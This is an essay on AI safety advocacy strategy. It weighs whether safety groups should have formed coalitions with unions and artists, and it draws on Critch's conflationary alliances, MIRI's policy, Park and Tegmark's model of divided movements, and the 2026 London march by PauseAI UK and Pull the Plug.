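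McCoy builds coalitions for a living, but the point is a good one, and an earlier essay by Leicht, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, supports it. Leicht predicted that AI agents could displace so many office workers that governments would turn to radical measures, from crackdowns on the technology to social programs they could not afford. That could happen whether or not safety advocates ally with anyone. Staying out of the coalition would keep their own message focused, but it wouldn't stop job losses from dominating the law. McCoy's criticism would have had less force in 2023, when quiet work with officials was producing an executive order and a British testing institute. Joining the coalition also doesn't guarantee that a testing clause survives.

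### Manufactured support and guilt by association

In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gives much of the credit to public opposition, voiced by populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about the much larger number of voters who may feel the same way. If a donor paid to assemble the protesters, they are poor evidence of what other voters think. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety groups got their money. Leicht feared that once they found donors behind a popular movement, they would dismiss spontaneous support as well.

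John Sherman, who runs a media project on AI risk, was outraged by the essay and read it as an attempt to keep the public out. Leicht answered that he didn't object to people engaging with the issue, only to building up that engagement as a strategy.

This objection doesn't apply to the unions and guilds of 2023, since nobody could have mistaken the striking Hollywood writers for a front for safety donors. It would apply if those donors paid unions to campaign about extinction. A hostile journalist would probably find the grants, and the unions' own demands might lose credibility too.

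The moratorium vote is also odd evidence for avoiding alliances. Most of the people who opposed the moratorium alongside Bannon presumably had reasons other than the risk of extinction, and safety advocates still got the result they wanted. One can accept Leicht's reading, that spontaneous support is worth more than organized support, and still think safety advocates should look for allies who are already angry.

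He also thinks experts would suffer for the movement's mistakes. Most people know little about AI safety, so a badly behaved protest could become most of what they know about it. Research on environmental protest describes a "radical flank effect", in which a confrontational group can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. Rogers gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but according to Social Change Lab's research, it made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht doubts that safety experts could benefit this way, because the same donors would probably fund both them and the protesters.

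A screenwriters' guild is clearly separate from a safety think tank, so an unpopular strike would be unlikely to discredit people who test models. The worst embarrassment so far came from someone much closer to the safety movement itself. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reports that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and written online about existential risk. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht was right that safety advocates would have to answer for other people's violence, but they would have had to answer for this attack even if they had never spoken to a union.

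### Allies who mean different things by the same word

One forum commenter with misgivings about joint protests warned of "conflationary alliances", a term Andrew Critch introduced in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness" and pressed each to describe the process they had in mind. They gave 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's body is. More than 80 percent of the time, people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable.

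Critch concluded that an alliance can grow because its members are confused. Everyone who values some inner experience can join a campaign to protect "conscious beings", and the more meanings "conscious" has, the more people can join. Asking for a definition threatens the alliance because a precise answer would split it into factions, so members learn to avoid the question, often without intending to. Critch interviewed people informally and reported their answers from memory, so the interviews are weak evidence about consciousness, but the mechanism is plausible without them.

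"Safety" could easily work this way. Suppose a union, an illustrators' group and a safety organization campaign together for "safe AI". The alliance holds until a senator's aide asks for a draft bill. The union wants a ban on firing by algorithm, the illustrators want a consent requirement for training data, and the safety organization wants tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons. They can choose among these demands and risk a split, or leave "safe" undefined in the bill and let a regulator or a court decide what it means.

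Allies don't need to share a motive to avoid this problem. The introduction to Critch's series, *Conflationary Alliances*, mentions the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks support the same principles for their own reasons. According to the introduction, such strategies tend to produce conflationary alliances but don't have to. A writer who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction can both support a halt to training runs above a certain size and mean the same thing by it. Critch's own rule is to build an alliance on a conflated word only when willing to acknowledge openly that people may mean different things by it. The groups of 2023 could have followed that rule, though a coalition that starts by listing its disagreements will probably be smaller.

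### Whether people must understand superintelligence first

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, announced the march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*. In his experience, most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition until they have to work with groups that don't emphasize existential risk. One commenter replied with a different argument against such coalitions from Leicht's. The commenter thought that substantial help would come from policies like barring private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and negotiating an international pause with China. In the commenter's view, no government will do anything so drastic unless the people involved have a nearly accurate picture of what superintelligence is and why nobody knows how to control it.

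That picture is hard to convey. The commenter found that even staff at the AI labs tend to imagine a much more competent version of today's chatbots, when the worry is about a system that automates science and outmaneuvers its opponents. Talking about present harms makes this mistake more likely, unless the speaker can connect those harms to the central problem. The commenter would have felt differently about a coalition if workable, politically feasible policies already existed and only lacked votes.

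Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a limit of about eight GPUs in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on their book's website. They accept that something would be lost if people could not own more unmonitored H100s than that, a powerful chip in 2024. They would rather set the limit too low, which would hamper a few projects, than too high, which they expect would kill everyone. A voter who doesn't share that expectation would find the rule absurd.

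The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Soares, made a similar case in its 2024 communications strategy. Policymakers form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that these compromises would make any law meant to keep humanity alive ineffective. It believes policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, including their own children.

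Leicht and MIRI both distrust coalitions but disagree about almost everything else. Leicht thinks the right policies are uncertain and keep changing, so experts need room to adjust them, and he cited the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a sign of how crude a popular message would become. MIRI thinks the right policy is drastic and already known. Safety advocates in 2023 could not have fully embraced both arguments, because a demand for a worldwide shutdown would need little revision from year to year.

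MIRI's "if and only if" is too strong in both directions. According to PauseAI, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support, so understanding wasn't sufficient there. It may not be necessary either, since British voters made a drastic change in 2016 without agreeing on why they wanted it. The argument is stronger about what happens after a law passes. A pause would have to last for years and survive offers to weaken it, and an ally who supported it only to save jobs might accept a deal that guaranteed the jobs and let training resume.

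In 2023 most politicians were hearing about superintelligence for the first time, if at all. Confusing them then would have done more damage than confusing them in 2026. People who accept this argument therefore have good reason to think safety advocates were right to campaign alone, at least at first.

### Groups that keep to one issue

MIRI made a single undiluted message its policy in 2024. It aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in the meantime it asked governments and labs to prepare an "off switch", the controls needed to halt dangerous development later. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic, partly because it thought that a watered-down message wouldn't motivate such drastic action and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. But MIRI also said that many other organizations were already building coalitions, while few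 were being blunt. It left protests to others because it didn't think it would be good at them. So its policy was partly a division of labor, and doesn't imply that nobody should have approached the unions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think bluntness has worked. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* they cite politicians' statements about superintelligence from the summer of 2025, though they add that the officials who agree with them can't solve the problem unless far more join in. They have also become less isolated. In February 2026 they met at MIRI's offices with Senator Bernie Sanders, whose politics center on the power of billionaires, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march the next month, according to Transformer.

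PauseAI UK has a more practical reason for its focus. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that the group is the largest AI protest organization and presents itself as concerned with the risks of future AI, so people who share that concern tend to join it. The group leaves mass persuasion to organizations with more money and expects AI progress to bring in most of its new members. Miller puts its total cost at around £100,000 a year, which wouldn't buy much of a publicity campaign. A narrow message helps a group that size attract people who share its concern, and it evidently didn't rule out a joint march.

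PauseAI US keeps to one demand but is flexible about the message. Felix de Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer that it welcomes people worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. An illustrator worried about copyright or a nurse worried about layoffs could join without mentioning extinction, but would have to ask for a pause.

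## The case for: safety advocates lacked the numbers to win alone

Supporters of a broad alliance think safety advocates were too few to force limits on some of the world's richest companies by themselves. PauseAI US can recruit illustrators and nurses one at a time, but a union can bring thousands of members at once. Supporters think this difference mattered more in 2023 than any blurring of the message, because advocates who campaigned alone kept their demand intact but failed to win it.

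### Small crowds and large unions

Protests about catastrophic risk alone still draw small crowds. One of the largest was a PauseAI march in London on November 21, 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Ajansı) reported only hundreds. That September, about two dozen people came to a San Francisco rally against the AI race, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

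*The State of the Unions 2026* (Manzo and Bruno, 2026) reports that American unions gained 411,000 members in 2025. Illinois has 759,000 union members. If one in 500 of them had joined a protest, they would have outnumbered the London marchers.

Safety advocates needed a partner much larger than themselves, and the American labor movement was one even as it shrank. The usual objection is that unions are weak and getting weaker. A commenter on the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* called their membership low and declining as a share of the workforce. Membership grew in 2025 by the most since 2008, and the share of workers in unions edged up to 10 percent, but this didn't reverse the long decline. In the 1950s, more than one in three private-sector workers belonged to a union, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The case for tripling union membership*.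 Manzo and Bruno also attribute part of the 2025 gain to public employees who turned to unions because of federal actions, a reason unrelated to AI.

A more serious problem is that union members may not want what safety advocates want. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a divided movement. Building data centers has given electricians, carpenters and plumbers steady work while other private construction shrinks, and their unions have fought state and national limits on data centers. In March 2026, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI. The American Federation of Teachers trains teachers to use AI with money and help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its president does not support a national moratorium on data centers. After an official of an electricians' local defended data centers in the *New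 York Times*, the president of an office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against them.

The building trades would probably have been less hostile in 2023, before the biggest construction projects and the deal with OpenAI. But AI did not threaten electricians' jobs then either, so they had little reason to join. Safety advocates could more realistically have hoped to recruit the writers, the actors and perhaps the office workers. These groups are a small part of the labor movement, but they far outnumber safety advocates.

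A broader message doesn't draw a crowd by itself. Two weeks after the PauseAI march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched through London with complaints that included data centers and the power of technology billionaires. Hundreds came, according to Mills, which is no more than PauseAI drew. The two marches may have competed for the same people, but the comparison suggests that an alliance draws people from organizations that already have members, and much less from adding causes to its message.

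### Who speaks for the people affected

Supporters of an alliance also think safety advocates lacked legitimacy. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the public's response to the field is mostly "Who are you guys?" Some insiders share the worry. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the biggest complaints about their own community were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. One of them, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell sincere concern from a desire for power because both lead to fundraising and back-room deals. Another, Daniel Filan, imagined how it would look if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

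A union would have helped with this problem because it has no stake in an AI lab and its leaders answer to members. McCoy, the coalition organizer at Humans First, wants a movement centered on the people AI already hurts, mainly because he expects them to fight hardest. They include content moderators in Nairobi, graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by deepfakes. Few of them work in AI safety. Women are over twice as worried about AI as men, according to the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll, but few work in the field, especially in technical jobs.

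Credibility on one subject doesn't automatically carry over to another. A copywriter who has lost her job to a chatbot is credible about layoffs, but a senator has no special reason to believe her about runaway AI. She can show the senator that voters want something done, and a safety researcher can then explain what to do, but only if she wants the researcher there.

McCoy thinks she would, because he believes job losses and surveillance stem from the same problem that safety advocates are fighting, which is that investors and executives answer to nobody. This is only partly right. Companies that answer to nobody can take reckless risks, but a publicly owned laboratory under close democratic oversight could also build a system it couldn't control. A coalition based on McCoy's view might therefore win a law on corporate accountability and stop there, having given its legitimacy to a different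 demand from the one safety advocates brought to it.

Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, puts extinction first but believes the way to reach people about it is through concerns such as children and data centers. He wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Such speakers would probably be more persuasive than researchers and less predictable. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman to engage the public. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

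### Votes, strikes and local chapters

Leading the Future, a pro-AI political network backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy told Transformer that safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion, and needed allies with power of their own. Others reached the same conclusion in 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a fairly mild safety bill that the leading AI companies had opposed.

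Votes are one source of such power. Campaigns against data centers did well in local ballots during the November 2026 midterms, which Mills Rodrigo considers evidence of political momentum. Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area. These voters could ally with safety advocates, though a town can reject a data center without affecting what a lab trains elsewhere.

Strikes are harder to use against catastrophic risk. The Hollywood writers could shut down film production because the studios employed them, but they didn't work for OpenAI, so their strike could not have stopped a training run. The guild's members could have offered safety advocates publicity, campaign volunteers and pressure on legislators, which are useful but weaker than a strike. A commenter on another forum post, *Unions for AI safety?*, suggested that members of an education union could instead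 refuse to spend money on AI products until the companies met certain safety standards, though the teachers' federation has since moved in the opposite direction.

Social Change Lab, the research group where Rogers worked on AI activism, gives a more general account of when movements take off in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence. It lists five ingredients: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources such as money and networks, and a political system open to change. It points to the Hollywood strikes and to protests by Google workers against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI in drone warfare. Google withdrew from the program after the protests. These efforts stayed separate, and nobody connected them to warnings about extinction.

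By this list, safety advocates and unions in 2023 each had some of what the other lacked. Safety advocates had donors and access to officials, but their grievance was about something that had not happened yet. The writers had a grievance, a story that anyone could follow and a picket line that reporters could cover. Neither had a disaster to point to. The list is too loose to predict whether a combined movement would have succeeded, and Social Change Lab doesn't discuss whose demands would have come first. Social Change Lab also thought people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, which was probably truer in 2023 than it is now. An alliance in 2023 would have had to create much of the public anger that one in 2026 could draw on.

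The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition is a small working example of the kind of alliance supporters want. An experienced local activist founded it in 2026 to connect AI safety groups with the public. Its members include the effective altruism chapter at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. It advocates for AI safety in general and for a bilateral AI treaty, presumably between the United States and China.

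Two unions have joined a coalition whose main demand comes from safety advocates, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about dilution. But the coalition is new and has won nothing to divide, and the unions have not yet had to choose between a treaty and something their members want more. Some of a union's 1,000 members may not even have heard of the treaty. Even an admirer of the coalition thinks that alone it might at most make Pennsylvania's senators a bit more interested in safety, and hopes that groups in other cities will copy it. Safety advocates could have tried this in 2023, since it takes only an organizer who knows both communities.

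### Unions inside AI companies

*Unions for AI safety?* argues that unions could slow AI development most directly at the companies that build it. The people who train frontier models are hard to replace, and a union that covered several labs could demand a slower pace from all of them at once and strike if they refused. It could also protect employees who report dangers. In the discussion of *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter argued that ordinary job security would help even if the union never took up AI safety, because people speak up more readily when their employer can't easily fire them. The commenter also thought workers should be more cautious than managers, since they share the danger but receive less of the profit.

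Others doubted that AI workers would use their power this way. Many own shares in their company, and some left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. One commenter had talked with employees at major labs and thought they were generally less concerned about safety than their bosses. Another expected a union of AI workers to resemble unions in the fossil fuel industry, which defend their members' jobs whatever the effect on everyone else. *Unions for AI safety?* replied that the workers need not be more cautious than management, because a company that has to negotiate with a union will probably move more slowly than one that doesn't. It could name no union that had pushed for faster development. But unions usually slow work down to protect their own members from injury, and building a system that endangers the whole world may pose no such risk to the workers who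 build it.

Google DeepMind staff in London are now testing part of this argument by seeking union recognition. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two British unions asked a government body on November 12, 2026, to order a ballot on recognizing them. About 1,000 employees would qualify, or 1,200 according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Anger at the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza motivated much of the campaign, and the organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and respects its employees' right to decide.

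So the comparison with fossil fuel unions was too pessimistic for at least some AI workers, who are organizing over harm to strangers, though not over extinction. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, American tech workers' groups and the Communications Workers of America call for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Like most union demands, this would limit how AI is deployed. A right to refuse projects could do more for safety because it would let engineers stay off a training run that seemed too dangerous, but this would slow the lab only if many of them refused.

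AI workers would have had more bargaining power in 2023 than they do now. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the introduction to an interview with two labor writers attributes the recent loss of that power to AI in particular. But software engineers had little interest in unions when their bargaining power was greatest. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organized labor until AI and immigration enforcement gave them new reasons to join. An American union drive in 2023 would also have needed a majority of the vote to win recognition, and a union that slowed one lab would have helped that lab's competitors.

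The commenter who raised this problem proposed an association of AI workers across companies and countries, in the spirit of the atomic scientists' federation, which would not need a majority at any one lab. In July 2026, staff of competing labs did something similar when they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 employee signatures. According to Fortune (2026), the signers asked government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, so we can't tell from the letter whether staff would push harder than their managers. But over a thousand AI workers did agree on something close to a catastrophic-risk demand without a union and without diluting it for anyone.

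Less specialized workers around the labs are easier to organize. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reported that about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies authorized a strike in September 2026. They work for contractors, and their dispute was about labor practices. Safety advocates who had supported such workers for years might have some claim on their help, but the guards would have to want to act on AI.

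### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided movement

Supporters of an alliance mostly argue from experience and analogy, but in October 2023 Park and Tegmark tried to show mathematically when a divided movement should unite. They imagine a conflict between a "pro-human movement" and an "AI replacement movement". The pro-human movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people work instead of replacing them. It has *m* parts, such as artists, unions and safety advocates, and its opponents have *n*. The opponents' total strength, including money, staff and public support, is *s* times the pro-human movement's.

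The conflict is a series of battles between one part from each side. The movement divides its total strength of 1 equally among its *m* parts, so each has strength 1/*m*. Each of the opposing side's *n* parts has strength *s*/*n*. A side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of its part, so the movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

Each victory moves the front line one step toward the opponents and each defeat moves it one step back. The movement wins the whole conflict when it is *n* victories ahead and loses when it is *m* defeats behind. Mathematicians call this a gambler's ruin, after a gambler who keeps betting until one player has all the money. The movement's overall chance of winning is

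q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)],

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) in the special case where *sm* = *n* and every battle is a coin toss.

Suppose the opponents have four parts and are twice as strong as the movement, so *n* = 4 and *s* = 2. A united movement has strength 1 in every battle and faces parts of strength one half, so it wins two battles in three. Its chance of winning the conflict is about 0.52. If it splits in two, it wins half its battles and its chance of winning the conflict falls to 0.33. If it splits in four, it wins one battle in three and its chance falls to 0.06. The formula gives these chances for three levels of opposing strength.

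| Strength of opponents | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| s = 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Unity is clearly best against the strong opponent and worst against the weak one. Park and Tegmark prove a general version of the first result, that if *s* is large enough, the chance of winning is highest when the movement has one part and falls toward zero as it splits into more parts.

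The result for weak opponents follows from the rules of the game. Splitting weakens each part but lets the movement survive more defeats. A movement with four parts can fall three battles behind and still recover, while a united one is eliminated if it loses its first battle. The model may make unity look too risky, because real coalitions don't collapse after one defeat. Safety advocates could lose a vote in Congress and return the next year, with or without allies. On the other hand, groups that merge in the model keep all their strength, losing none to quarrels over strategy or to members who leave in disgust.

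Park and Tegmark think the strong-opponent case is realistic because the AI industry has so much money and its models keep improving. That is plausible, but nobody has measured *s*, and the industry can lose despite its wealth, as it did when 99 senators voted against the moratorium on state laws. Luck also matters, and a more general version of the model includes a parameter for how reliably the stronger side wins a battle. If every battle is pure chance, the movement does best by splitting into as many parts as possible.

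The same formula is also a reason to seek allies inside the AI companies. Park and Tegmark describe whistleblowers as a way to divide the other side. If the opponents in the example split into eight parts instead of four, with the same total strength, a united movement's chance of winning rises from 0.52 to 0.75. A union at DeepMind could help in this way even if it never joined a coalition.

### Who would agree to unite

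Groups join a larger coalition voluntarily in the second stage of the model. Each member pays a cost *c* at the start. If the movement wins, each member then receives a benefit *b* in every later period, and discounts future benefits at a rate *r*. The sum of all those benefits is *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1). Everyone has to agree, so any member can veto the coalition. A member will refuse if

[1/(e^r − 1)] × (b/c) × (gain in the chance of winning) < 1.

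If two groups merge when *s* = 2 and *n* = 4, their chance of winning rises from 0.33 to 0.52, a gain of about 0.18. Suppose that a year of victory is worth as much to a member as what they give up by joining. A fairly patient member, with *r* = 0.1, gets 1.7 on the left side and joins, while a member with *r* = 0.25 gets 0.64 and refuses, though both value winning equally. Park and Tegmark call the second member myopic, and predict that myopia keeps movements divided because solidarity requires sacrifice now and brings its reward later.

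Defeatism has the same effect. If the patient member believes that the opponents are 20 times as strong, the merger seems to raise the chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to justify merging. Sherman reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He told Transformer that his task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference." Blunt talk about extinction can therefore encourage people to join by raising the perceived benefit of winning, but it can also discourage them if they come away thinking that nobody can stop the labs.

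Members may also refuse because they expect to win anyway, or because they underestimate what AI will do to them. Park and Tegmark think digital artists underestimated AI in 2022, when some took comfort in claims that AI art was overhyped. Midjourney's pictures improved greatly within a year, and many artists lost income. Safety advocates had rightly advised artists to take the technology seriously, while skeptical AI ethicists had advised the opposite.

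Finally, some members may expect to gain if the other side wins. Park and Tegmark call them collaborationists. The word is loaded when applied to electricians who need work, but the building trades fit the definition fairly well in 2026. Under the model's unanimity rule, one such union could block a coalition of the whole AFL-CIO. Safety advocates could have avoided that veto by approaching individual unions, as the Pittsburgh coalition did.

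Park and Tegmark support these predictions with historical examples. In Italy, Napoleon's 38,000 troops defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating the two armies. Packaging companies created Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements against littering divided people who wanted to pick up trash from people who wanted less packaging. That division is quite similar to the one between people concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about its future harms. But both examples were chosen to illustrate the model, and in both, division led to defeat, so they don't show how often a united movement wins something its founders didn't want.

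### Adding dilution to the model

We can't answer that question with the model either. It is built on the assumption that every member wants the same victory, so no member can dilute the demands by trading away another's. The victory that Park and Tegmark describe is also closer to what unions want than to what safety advocates want. If governments restricted AI to uses that help human workers, a lab might still train a dangerous model and keep it for internal research.

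Dilution is easy to add as an illustration, though Park and Tegmark did not do so. Let *a* be the fraction of the safety advocates' demand that survives the alliance, so that *a* = 1 means the whole demand and *a* = 0 means none of it. Assume that separate campaigns, if they win, get the whole demand, and ignore the costs of joining. Safety advocates should then unite with others only if

a > q(separate) / q(united).

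When two groups merge at *s* = 2, the alliance must preserve at least 0.33/0.52, or about 0.65, of the demand to be worthwhile. If artists, unions and safety advocates start as three separate groups and all merge, that threshold falls to about 0.29, because they have so little chance of winning when divided. Against an opponent of equal strength, two groups should not merge even if the whole demand survives, since they are slightly more likely to win apart.

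A fair comparison is between the coalition's bill and one that safety advocates passed alone, which might also have required compromise. If they could expect to keep only 80 percent of their demand in a bill passed without allies, the two-group threshold would fall from 0.65 to about 0.52.

People also interpret the fraction differently. Someone who wants better testing might reasonably say that half of a testing law does half the good. For MIRI, which distrusts compromise, partial survival is worth nothing, so *a* becomes the probability that the alliance preserves the demand completely. An alliance of two groups that reliably delivered 70 percent of a testing law would therefore pass the first person's test but fail MIRI's, however many union members it brought.

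## Limited alliances: one shared demand, separate organisations

An alliance that left the safety advocates' demand intact would be worth joining even if it improved their chances only slightly. Several people on the safety side have therefore looked for ways to work with labor and artists with little risk of diluting the demand. They would share a single demand or a single event with their allies and keep everything else separate. The drawback is that such limited commitments may also limit how much the allies help each other.

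### Ways to limit an alliance

PauseAI US asks its members to agree only about a pause, so an influx of illustrators shouldn't change the demand as long as the leaders enforce that rule. The rule doesn't protect the message, because a reporter who interviews ten members at a protest may hear ten different worries. PauseAI UK's name is an extra safeguard. Miller has acknowledged that campaigners often have short-term reasons to water down a demand, and the group is glad that its name commits it to a strong one. If it settled for a law on training data, its supporters would almost certainly notice.

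Miller also kept PauseAI UK distinct from Pull the Plug when they organized their joint march. Each group had its own demands and its own sign-up page, so it can invite the people who signed up to its next protest under its own slogan. Having separate demands also leaves each group free to bargain. If ministers offered compulsory testing of frontier models but refused to fund citizens' assemblies, PauseAI UK could accept without breaking a promise. The separation does not help either group draw attention to its own demands on the day, because passers-by see a single crowd.

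Leicht's narrow groups for workers and for artists would be even more separate, and safety experts would keep making their own case. Without a joint platform, no group could rewrite another's demand or veto its deals. The groups could still take the same side on a vote, as opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws did in 2025. But legislators could also satisfy them one at a time, starting with the easiest to please, which would probably not be the group asking for limits on frontier training.

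Yudkowsky and Soares limit their demand to a ban on superintelligence, so that a novelist who hates AI art and a programmer who loves it can both sign. This works if the demand is precise enough that both mean the same thing by it. The ban does nothing about AI's effect on novels, so the novelist has to care enough about superintelligence to sign anyway.

### The London march

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug tried Miller's version on February 28, 2026, when they marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug was only a few months old. According to Transformer, Harry Atkinson, who had edited stories for films, set it up with Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI named one other partner, Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Picture-book illustrators and at least one musician came, but no union or artists' guild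 was among the main partners. The march is therefore better evidence about working with people who share artists' and workers' worries than about working with the organizations that represent artists and workers.

Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's recollection, puts the turnout in the thousands, which no other count supports.

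The two groups advertised the same march differently. PauseAI's sign-up page demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support "a pause in principle", which meant promising to stop if every other company and country stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he would support such a pause. Pull the Plug's page, *March Against The Machines* (2026), repeated the group's call for citizens' assemblies on AI and mentioned neither a pause nor extinction. PauseAI changed the title of its page at some point, and the other version invited people to an "AI Safety March".

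A promise from chief executives is a much milder demand than a treaty, but Pull the Plug wasn't the reason PauseAI asked for one. PauseAI had first asked for a pause in principle two years before Hassabis agreed to one, long before Pull the Plug existed. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition's statement to the government jointly called for AI to be safe and under democratic control, but set out the citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research separately. "Safe" is the kind of word Critch warned about, but here a reader could see what each group meant by it. So the march shows no sign that the alliance changed the safety advocates' demand.

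### Who came and what they heard

Attention is harder to judge, partly because accounts differ on how many marchers each group brought. One marcher guessed from sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought about three people for every one from PauseAI. PauseAI UK later described the groups as equal in number. Of the 300 marchers, about 75 came from PauseAI by the first account and 150 by the second.

Both figures are higher than the previous summer's turnout of a few dozen, so more people probably marched for a pause this time, even if they made up only a quarter of the crowd. But a critic of PauseAI UK's growth figures put the earlier turnout nearer 75, which would mean no growth under the lower estimate. PauseAI's protests had also been growing without a partner. The march shows that an alliance can produce a larger crowd, but it is unclear whether this one brought out more people for a pause.

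PauseAI may have had a larger share of the placards than of the marchers. An attendee who wrote about the day on LessWrong thought that about half the placards were PauseAI's, a third were Pull the Plug's and the rest were homemade. PauseAI had handed out its placards at the start. If the three-to-one estimate is right, PauseAI made up a quarter of the marchers but supplied about half the placards, which suggests that a small partner can regain some attention by bringing plenty of placards.

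The attendee who wrote the LessWrong account expects superintelligence to kill everyone, is otherwise enthusiastic about AI, and was mostly unhappy with the protest. The attendee enjoyed walking with people who seemed to be against human extinction, and liked the speech by Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organization, but found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". One speaker complained about monopolies and shareholders, and another objected to powering data centers with nuclear reactors. Extinction came up a few times, but to the attendee the event seemed like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. Transformer's account of the speeches is friendlier but broadly similar. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk while the guests talked about other things, and one guest, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

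The attendee guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller partners had chosen most of the speakers, and that speakers do more to set the tone of a march than a few extra marchers do. If so, Miller's precautions had a gap, because PauseAI UK controlled its own web page and demand but shared the choice of speakers. A stricter agreement would have fixed how many speakers each group could choose, or asked every speaker to mention the pause, but a partner with three times as many supporters might well have refused it.

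A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the account seemed about right but that the march had been a success. Attendance had gone up, and in the volunteer's words, "Dilution cost was low." The march was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, most of whom have hardly thought about superintelligence. Someone who arrives worried about losing power to AI companies can come to worry about losing control of AI. That is plausible, though nobody checked whether any of the marchers' concerns had changed in this way.

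Another marcher, who wanted more about superintelligence, suggested a chant about everyone dying, which got some traction at the front of the march. The unhappy attendee evidently never heard it. People at opposite ends of a long march can come away with different ideas of what it was for. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column in *The Spectator*, Evans (2026) describes what was probably the same chant and says the marchers repeated it enthusiastically, but otherwise treats the event as a protest against robots and automation.

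The march ended in a church hall, where people sat at a dozen or so tables to discuss their concerns about AI and what to do about them. One person from each table summarized the conversation for the room, and then someone gave an overall summary. At the LessWrong attendee's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Extinction came first in a long list in both that table's summary and the overall one. Someone from another table reported that everyone there could agree people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

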